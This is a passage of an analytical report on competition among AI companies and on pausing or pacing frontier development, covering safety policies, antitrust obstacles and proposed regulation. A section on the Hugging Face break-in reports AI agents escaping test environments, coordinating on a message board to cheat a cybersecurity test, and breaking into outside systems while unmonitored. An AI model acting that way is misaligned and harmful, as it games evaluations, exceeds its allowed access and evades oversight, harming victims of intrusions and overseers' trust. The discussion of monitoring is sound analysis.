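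Anthropic went further and dropped a promise to pause training. Its first policy, in September 2023, implied that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe how an exception to this promise grew. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, extended it to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

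The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains narrower commitments that depend on what competitors do. The strongest commitments apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast, which suggests that this threshold may be close. The last row of the table follows from the other rows but is not in the policy.

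| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads with a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | Match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
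| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. But it has left itself free to continue in the last row, where the race models predict the strongest pressure to cut corners. The first two commitments also require clear evidence about rivals, most of which companies keep secret. Better verification could therefore make Anthropic more cautious without any change to the policy.

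Of the evidence from company documents, this revision comes closest to showing that competition weakened a safety rule. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. However, the company acted in anticipation, and it acknowledges in the policy that no developer had yet had to pause while less careful ones carried on.

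Anthropic also had reasons besides competition to revise its policy. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, argued that some of the highest security standards are not yet achievable, which would be a problem even for a company without rivals. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and that they already doubted it would ever pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would break, though they worry that others will use the change as an excuse.

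### The Hugging Face break-in

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test, although nobody had told them to. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that the agents were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realized.

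METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had used a message board to cooperate on cheating and that about 700 had taken part in the attack (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). OpenAI had missed several chances to discover this. The earliest came in late May, about seven weeks before Hugging Face's announcement, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board.

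OpenAI had not run its monitoring on the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to Pachocki, the company's chief scientist (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). His explanation attributes the failure to an error of judgment.

A later report made haste look more important. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives months before the break-in because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say the company added no safeguards.

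OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts promptly on flaws that outside researchers find. He also said that the company needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its AI development. 杨 (2026) reports his response in a Chinese account of the Times report, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* ("OpenAI had warnings from staff before its AI went out of control, but executives chose to ignore them").

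The two explanations are compatible. Executives who underestimate a model will see little reason to delay it, and a deadline gives them a reason not to examine it too closely. The emails show that a release date counted against better monitoring, but not that the measures the employees wanted would have covered the model that escaped. A tight schedule also doesn't fully explain the missed signs, since a team had already seen part of the problem in May.

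Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires a new monitoring system when training its most capable models by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and that the system, which aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, increases compute use by about 20%. If compute limits training speed, a run that would have taken ten weeks takes twelve.

A company might risk a break-in to save two weeks. In the short-race model of Han and colleagues, a speed advantage of 1.2 is enough to create a dilemma zone that runs from a risk of 0.17 to 0.72. The model assumes that the faster company always wins. Even if that isn't true in practice, a two-week precaution can be hard to maintain when a rival might skip it.

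### Other warnings at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had received warnings before the emails. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security. Insiders are well placed to judge this, but they were inferring a motive. Some of their concerns predate the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, so OpenAI's security problems began before the rush that followed the launch.

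Some of the reported conduct doesn't look like a response to rivals. Outside researchers told the Times that they had found flaws exposing employees' internal messages and users' chats, and that OpenAI at first ignored their reports. Ignoring such reports saves a company very little time in a race with Google, so weak management is at least as good an explanation.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, weeks after the break-in. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle different parts of the work. The original report described the change as streamlining before a public share offering. If so, the pressure came from investors, and a company with few rivals might feel it too.

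Safety rules, as well as competition, can lead companies to rush testing. Anthropic's first safety policy required new tests every three months. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The lapses were minor, but Anthropic concluded that the short interval had encouraged frequent testing over thorough testing, and extended the interval to six months.

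After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had also escaped from supposedly sealed environments and broken into three organizations, as early as April. Anthropic had a reputation for being more cautious, but it had the same kind of failure and did not notice it sooner.

### Restraint that cost something

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, Axios reported. The company gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their software. It first offered a model of the same class for general use on June 9, when it launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

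Anthropic gave up about nine weeks of general sales of what was probably its best product. It may have been able to take that risk. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of trend. A company with a smaller lead would have risked more by waiting. The restriction limited customers' access but did not stop Anthropic from developing later models.

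OpenAI's restraint affected development itself. Besides its two-week pause after the break-in, it put its largest training run on hold and, Yang reports, held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. This is good evidence that a company can pause unilaterally despite competition. It is weaker evidence that companies will pause before something goes wrong, because OpenAI stopped after a public embarrassment, when continuing, like pausing, would have hurt the company.

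The timing of OpenAI's rule changes is less reassuring. In its 2025 framework, the company expected to update its rules before any model reached the Critical level. It announced the changes on August 18, 2026, when it already had preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have reached that level. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the company's first Critical model and called for stronger safeguards.

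The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The practical benefit is uncertain, because Moonshot later released the model's weights, and Center for AI Safety points out that malicious users can modify open-weight models to get around safeguards. Still, Moonshot chose a lower score on a test that rivals and customers could see, even though it was trying to catch up and, in the simplest race models, a company in that position is the least likely to do so.

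### Do companies also compete on safety?

Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but argues that a "race to the top" counteracts it. Companies can adopt safety techniques that others publish. Recruits, customers and journalists may also favor a company for its responsible practices, which gives its rivals a reason to copy them. Amodei's main evidence is that other companies became interested in Anthropic's practices after losing recruits over them. In the example of companies A and B, a race to the top would make it less profitable to hurry past a careful rival.

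The spread of safety frameworks supports the argument. Anthropic published the first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Meta, xAI, Amazon and the South Korean company Naver among the companies with one. Frameworks also became a model for laws in California, New York and the European Union. It is difficult to tell how much of the spread came from competition for staff and customers. Some companies may have adopted a framework because they expected governments to require one, as California now does.

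Competitor clauses also appeared at one company after another. Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, OpenAI announced its clause in April 2025, and Google's 2026 framework takes rivals' safeguards into account. The companies may have copied one another or reached the same conclusion independently. Either way, a practice can spread through the industry without making it safer.

Whether companies adopt and keep safety measures seems to depend heavily on how much those measures would hold them back. Publishing a framework hardly slows a company down, but keeping a promise to pause could lose it the lead, and even the company that introduced that promise later dropped it. Anthropic's commitment to match competitors' better safeguards is similarly limited, since it applies only when the cost is comparable and doesn't require a delay. The race to the top therefore appears to work best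 when companies have little incentive to cut corners.

Embedded evaluators are a harder case, because a company that admits them gives up some secrecy. Soon after Anthropic committed to admitting them, six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a White House accord that called for outside evaluators (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies may have been following Anthropic's example, but the president's involvement may also have influenced them. OpenAI's monitoring system could provide a clearer test of Amodei's argument, which will be considerably stronger if rivals adopt something equally expensive without a law or an accident of their own.

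Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Any gain in care therefore has to outweigh the lost time. The strategy may also weaken as AI automates research, because recruits will have less power to demand better practices if companies need fewer researchers.

### Competition, error, ambition or weak management

These cases don't establish that competition caused the lapses, because none of them shows what the company would have done without rivals. A monopoly's leaders can also set a release date and resent delays. They may want to build powerful AI quickly because they expect it to cure diseases or make them famous, and they may misjudge a new model however much time they have.

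The leading American developers face roughly the same competition, yet OpenAI has had the most incidents of this kind, according to 杨. Competitive pressure therefore can't explain the difference, but better management at the other companies or fuller disclosure by OpenAI might. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all reported that their models escaped from tests, so bad management at one company can't be the whole explanation. Something common to all four companies is probably involved, which could be competition or the fact that nobody in the industry understood what the new models could do.

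The public record is also a biased sample. Employees have a reason to tell reporters about a warning that executives ignored, but seldom about one that led to an extra week of uneventful testing. Companies publicize their own restraint. Counting the known cases of ignored warnings and of restraint would therefore be a poor way to judge how companies usually behave.

Better evidence would come from internal records of how long a company tested each model, which safeguards it skipped and what its rivals had just released. If testing got shorter after a rival's launch but not before other deadlines, competition would be the likely cause. Embedded evaluators could collect these records from several companies.

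The choice of policy depends on the cause. If companies hurry because of their rivals, a limit that applies to all of them removes much of the reason to hurry. If they hurry out of ambition, merging them into one company might not slow development. If the problem is mostly mistakes, inspections and shared incident reports could help even at the present pace. A rule requiring every company to monitor its most capable models during training would be useful in all three cases, because no company could gain 20% by skipping the monitoring. But the rule could not rely on the developer's own estimate of a model's abilities, since OpenAI underestimated the model that escaped and therefore left it unmonitored.

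## Whether companies can slow down without the state

If AI companies could agree to slow down together, governments would have less reason to force them to. So far they have not set a joint limit on the pace of development, though several have endorsed pacing and Anthropic has slowed some of its own work. Companies don't trust one another to hold back, and the agreements most likely to overcome that distrust are also the ones American antitrust law is most likely to forbid.

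### An ignored letter and a conditional offer

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI companies to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead thinks this was because none of them could be confident that the others would follow.

That is probably part of the explanation, but the letter was a poor test of whether companies can cooperate, because some of them saw no point in a pause. Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense at the time. A company with that view would have kept training even if it had trusted its rivals completely.

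By June 2026, Anthropic wanted at least the option to slow down. In its essay on AI that builds itself, the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner." Under the conditions Felstead quotes, several well-resourced companies in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same circumstances, and each be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to settle in advance what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would judge disputes. Anthropic thought that pausing alone would only change which company was in front.

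The example of companies A and B shows why checking matters so much. Suppose they agree to be careful for 12 months, their profits build up evenly over that time, and A starts hurrying as soon as it finds out that B has cheated. If B keeps its word, it earns 6. If it cheats for *d* months before A finds out, it earns

(8 × *d* + 3 × (12 − *d*)) / 12

which is more than 6 only if *d* is above 7.2. Inspectors who could catch B within seven months would therefore make the agreement hold without any fine. In a short race they would have to be much faster. If a few months of secret work could win the decisive prize, A's retaliation would come too late to matter.

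Anthropic's conditions are hard to meet. An agreement among American companies alone would not satisfy them, so the offer requires little of the company for now. In November, Amodei called a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, which is hard to reconcile with the June essay. Perhaps he was ruling out a pause now, while the essay was about having the option later. But if Anthropic's chief executive doesn't want a pause, better verification might not be enough to produce one.

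### The July letter and the September replies

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28 asked only that the United States help create, with other countries, the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

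This restraint helped the letter attract support. Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or whether it was time to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the letter was "softpedaling." He compared the signatories to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse and announce that it could greatly improve commutes.

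A copy of the list from the first day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz reproduces a rough count by company, with employee numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These shares are small, although people who didn't sign may have agreed with the letter. Senior staff were more likely to sign. Besides Amodei and Pachocki, the signatories included the chief scientist of Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies, but xAI was notably absent. OpenAI said that AI development might someday accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

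Some people wanted the companies to start coordinating without waiting for the federal government. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote when signing that he would like them to begin designing ways to coordinate voluntarily. The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further in a September letter released through the New York State Assembly (2026), calling on all frontier companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing.

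On September 12, Amodei published his three-step plan, which began with Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would match the promise (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk, who runs xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals that day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

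The rivals agreed on a remarkable amount, but the concrete part of their agreement concerned evaluators, whom six companies later endorsed in a White House accord. An evaluator can find out how fast a company is moving, but that need not slow the company down. No executive publicly offered to hold back a particular model if the others did the same.

### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic went further in November, postponing pretraining (the initial stage of training) for its next generation of models from that month to January, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety. No particular incident prompted it. Anthropic is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse.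 It had already moved dozens of technical staff from model capabilities to safety and security, and it is now moving more than 100 others.

The company also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on later ones, which Häggström thinks is far too short. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe choice is to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he decided that he should have written 85 instead of 50.

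Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has not adopted one that long on its own. Häggström objects to the principle as well as the length, arguing that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their rivals do. Anthropic would answer that a long wait could let a less careful developer take the lead. That answer assumes the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead, which a company is badly placed to judge about itself.

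Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment and a first small step, and he considers the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead, six weeks is half of its lead. But the delay is small compared with the recent acceleration. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as before, it makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in 104 weeks. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, which a delay in pretraining doesn't require, Anthropic would still make 92 weeks' worth that year, almost 1.8 times its old pace.

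So the steps can be too small to reduce the danger much, as Häggström says, and still be expensive for one company, as Amodei says. Rivals may not slow down too. Constantin reports that the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model's abilities. To slow down for much longer without falling behind, Anthropic would need an agreement.

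### What antitrust law forbids

The main obstacle to an agreement in the United States is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade." Courts examine most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Price-fixing is one of these, and agreements to limit output ordinarily are too. The Supreme Court explained in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that this is because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high."

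In a joint pause, rivals would promise one another not to build or sell new models for a while. Felstead warns that if a judge classified this agreement as a limit on output, the companies could not defend it by showing that it had made AI safer.

The *NCAA* case also shows that the automatic rule has exceptions. The NCAA, which governs American college sports, had restricted how many football games its members could sell to television. The Court applied the rule of reason because teams can't offer a competition unless they agree on some rules, but it still struck down the restrictions. AI companies would struggle to use the same argument, since each can build a model without the consent of the others.

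Even under the rule of reason, courts might not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that pressure to cut prices would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. This is close to the argument that competition makes AI companies careless. The Court called the engineers' defense a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, and that an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that its case was different.

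AI companies could reply that a pause that begins only when a model fails a safety test restricts much less than a ban on all competitive bidding. They could also argue that customers buy more AI when they can trust it, which would benefit competition as well as safety. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers have to advise it before any court has decided, and advising it to agree to a pause would mean asking it to risk years of litigation.

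### Four ways to arrange a pause

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme that illustrates the legal problem. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work on it, and other developers are warned and pause related work. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place, and work resumes only once the models meet set safety thresholds.

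The scheme comes in four versions. The table combines them with Felstead's assessment of the antitrust risk.

| Version | Why companies would pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure on each company | Low, because each decides for itself |
| Joint agreement | They have promised one another | High, and possibly illegal *per se* |
| Shared auditor | Each has a contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests | Lower than for a joint agreement, but still real |
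| Legal requirement | The law obliges them to | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The voluntary version is the safest legally but the least likely to work, since it leaves companies in the same position as in 2023. A joint agreement would give each company more reason to trust the others, but it would carry much more legal risk. The shared auditor is an attempt at a compromise in which companies would not promise each other anything directly, but one company's failed test would stop another's work.

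That last effect is the hardest to defend in court. Suppose A finds that its new model can design a dangerous virus. A warns B, and B stops work on a similar model that has not failed any test. B is right to stop for safety reasons, because its model may soon be able to do the same, but an antitrust lawyer would see a company withholding a product because a competitor told it about a problem with A's model.

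The other useful features create similar legal risks. A written commitment lets each company rely on the others, but it also gives a plaintiff the terms of the agreement. Inspection reports reassure rivals that everyone has stopped, but they are also evidence that the companies carried out the agreement. Penalties for leaving show that the companies were no longer free to decide for themselves. Felstead calls this the "real quagmire," since a plaintiff must prove that an agreement existed, and a well-designed pause would supply the proof.

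The companies could try to leave less evidence by keeping the arrangement vague and informal, but then nobody could tell whether a rival was cheating. Courts also generally refuse to enforce agreements that break antitrust law, so a company that left an illegal pause early might not have to pay any agreed penalty.

Companies can cooperate in many ways that fall well short of a pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, discusses joint safety testing, sharing information and pooling resources. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests. Such work could make development safer at a given speed, and companies can probably do a lot of it now. Slowing down carries the greatest legal risk and is also what companies would find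 hardest to do alone.

### A lawsuit based on public statements

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide and are seeking an injunction and triple damages.

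In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) writes that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on executives' public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI need not wait for one. The plaintiffs cite the request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without a waiver as evidence of intent.

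They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Huamani reports that they also don't object if a company slows down by itself or asks Congress for regulation. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, even warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. His argument is against letting the companies decide among themselves, so it would be compatible with a government limit.

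The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove an agreement. Executives who say the industry should slow down are expressing an opinion, and none of the statements that Huamani and Stan report specifies how much slower anyone would go. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs because it confirms private contact, but the companies may have discussed only safety testing. Internal documents could matter more than any public statement if the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to see them.

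Damages alone might not deter a large company. Suppose ten million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a year-long slowdown makes the service worth 10% less to them. Their loss is $240 million, which treble damages would raise to $720 million, or about 1% of the annual revenue Anthropic was on course for in August. Business customers could claim much more. But a company that expected a pause to prevent a catastrophe would presumably be willing to pay. An injunction would be the bigger problem, because a court could order the companies to end the pause.

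The lawsuit could also discourage companies from saying things they need to say. A natural way to start cooperating on a collective-action problem is to announce, "We will slow down if you do." Anthropic made an offer like that in June. If a court accepts that a public offer and a friendly reply amount to an agreement, companies will have a reason not to make such offers. Unilateral steps like Anthropic's delay carry less legal risk, especially if they don't depend on what rivals do.

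### Would a waiver or official guidance be enough?

Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between companies or "at least enable" them by issuing a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request much more broadly, reporting that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Permission to talk about safety is easier to justify than permission to limit output, but it would achieve less.

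Neither an exemption for the companies nor government limits on AI seems likely soon. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies, and President Trump has dismissed efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy," according to Huamani. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, but also proposes a way to structure safety talks until the government provides leadership.

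Antitrust specialists are skeptical too. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of experts how the law should treat companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another feared that technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete. The Chamber chose the panel and did not publish a count of the answers, so the answers are better evidence of the arguments specialists make than of how many specialists hold each view.

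The experts disagreed about whether antitrust law allows safety to be weighed against lost competition, which matters a lot for a pause. One was confident that the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but another thought that the *Professional Engineers* decision might prevent courts and agencies from considering this tradeoff at all. Given this disagreement, a company's lawyers can hardly promise that a court will approve a pause.

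Guidance could reduce the uncertainty. In March, Felstead suggested in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announce that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. Some of the Chamber's experts prefer that companies submit a specific plan to the agencies for an opinion, which could also limit what the companies do.

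But guidance mainly tells companies what the federal agencies intend to do. State attorneys general can still sue, and so can customers, who brought the September case. Only Congress could reliably remove that risk, with an exemption or a law that requires companies to stop. An exemption would allow companies to keep an agreement without making anyone join it, so a single developer that stayed out could undo the pause. A legal requirement would solve both problems, and Felstead considers it the cleanest option, although he doesn't expect one soon. One of the Chamber's experts also favors regulation, arguing that companies should get no exemption because the risks of frontier AI call for rules in advance.

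### Do the leaders want to protect their position?

Many critics think the companies want a slowdown because it would be good for business. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He accused them of wanting "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

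The concern is reasonable, because large companies can afford tests and paperwork that would bankrupt a small one, and an exemption could let them discuss much more than safety. But the critics don't agree on what regulation would do to the companies. Trump asked why the companies' leaders would want rules that, if strong, "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy." Both fears could be justified, since a weak rule might protect the leading companies while a strict one ruined them. It therefore makes more sense to judge particular proposals than to ask whether the companies want regulation.

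A second suspicion is that Anthropic's warnings are advertising. A company that says its AI may soon build its own successors is also telling investors that its product is extremely powerful. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, days before its June essay. The timing gave the company a motive to impress people, but doesn't show that this was why it published the essay. An offer to stop developing its most valuable products would probably deter investors if they thought Anthropic might do it, though they may have doubted that it would, given the conditions attached.

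The November delay is better evidence of sincerity because it required an immediate sacrifice. It also came after the share sale, which raised $81 billion on November 19, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic announced the delay 11 days later, when it no longer had those shares to sell. The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have thought the delay was too short to matter, expected Amodei's proposed rules to help Anthropic, or reacted to unrelated news. Whatever the reason, they did not punish the company for slowing down, although someone worried about shareholder pressure might have predicted that they would.

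O'Callahan (2026), who signed the July letter, responds to these suspicions in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*. He says he signed because he agreed with the letter, and he believes everyone he knows who signed was sincere. He suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if so many insiders were really this worried. He may well be right about his colleagues, but people can sincerely support a rule that also enriches their employer, and the rule may still be a good one even if the company supports it for selfish reasons.

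The suspicion is stronger for open-weight models, which compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's products and often cost much less. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* objects to Amodei's proposal that the government be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. It compares this to letting makers of new drugs design an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. Days before the July letter, nearly every major technology company, including OpenAI, had signed a different letter urging the government to protect open-source AI. Anthropic had not signed it, according to The AI Daily Brief.

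Safety is also a good reason to test open-weight models before release, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. A rule that applied only to the most capable models and had the government pay for the tests would address much of the concern about small competitors. If Anthropic opposed such a rule and supported a more expensive one, the critics would have a stronger case.

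The kind of speed limit a company supports could also reveal its motives. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival. A 60-day wait after each new model would delay both companies equally and preserve Anthropic's lead. A year-long cap at Anthropic's current level of capability would let the rival catch up after three months and stay level for the other nine. A company that mainly wanted to protect its position would support the wait and resist the cap.

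Amodei proposes a waiting period, but he also wants to block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved enough to match. Such a rule could stop the leader while others caught up. It could also favor Anthropic if the company is ahead on safety as well as capability, or if the government accepts Anthropic's own ideas about what counts as safe. Who sets the thresholds and judges the tests would therefore matter more than Amodei's sincerity.

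## Proposed interventions within one country

A week after the July letter, members of the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, suggested four ways the US government could slow American AI companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, call the ideas tentative, having spent less than a week on them. Executives, lawyers and other researchers have proposed other measures, from a short waiting period to a single government project. Useful points of comparison are what each proposal limits, who checks compliance, how a company could evade it and what its drawbacks are.

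An intervention's effect also depends on whether it makes racing less attractive or only inspects the resulting systems. In a short race, even with thorough inspections, developers are still tempted to cut corners if the rule changes neither the reward for winning nor the speed gained by unsafe work.

| Design | What it limits | Who checks | Effect on the incentive to race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All work that improves frontier models | Auditors of compute | Suspends the race but leaves the prize for later |
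| Minimum compute shares | Compute left for making models more capable | Auditors inside the company | Skipping safety research no longer frees compute |
| Nine-month lag | Use of new models in AI research | Auditors inside the company | Finishing a model first gives less of a head start |
| Risk ceiling | Estimated danger from a company's work | Outside assessors | Careless work can cost a company its right to continue |
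| Tests before release | Sales of models that fail | An agency or industry body | Little, if the company can still use the model itself |
| License to train | Training of models above a threshold | A government agency | Careless work puts the whole prize at risk |
| Liability | Nothing in advance | Courts, after the harm | Carelessness costs more, up to what the company owns |
| Tax on risk | Nothing outright | Assessors and the tax authority | Depends on the size of the tax |
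| Single state-led project | The number of developers | The government itself | Ends the race at home but not abroad |

### A pause, or a limit on research computing

The simplest of the four options is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those used only internally. Lifland and colleagues suggest enforcing it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Auditors would have little to interpret, since any training run would break the rule. A company might still run experiments on undeclared chips. Lifland and colleagues regard the pause as a stopgap and might skip it if catastrophic abilities seemed far enough away.

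Restarting AI development after a pause could be difficult. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would probably bring an "AI winter," a long period with little funding, because progress depends on growing investment and investors frighten easily. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks an extremely long halt is unlikely because people would not forget about a technology with such large benefits. Both could be right, since funding could collapse for years and still return.

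The second option keeps companies working but changes what they use their computers for. At least 70% of a company's compute would have to serve outside customers, and at least 25% would have to go to safety research whose code and results the company publishes, with limited exceptions. For a company with a million chips, this means:

| Use | Share | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Serving outside customers | at least 70% | 700,000 |
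| Published safety research | at least 25% | 250,000 |
| Everything else | at most 5% | 50,000 |

"Everything else" includes training new models, testing new algorithms, running AI assistants for the company's own engineers, and any safety research it wants to keep secret. These uses would get little compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an example company that uses 64% of its compute for research that makes models more capable, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research. If that company had a million chips, its capabilities research would shrink from 640,000 chips to at most 50,000, a cut of at least 92%.

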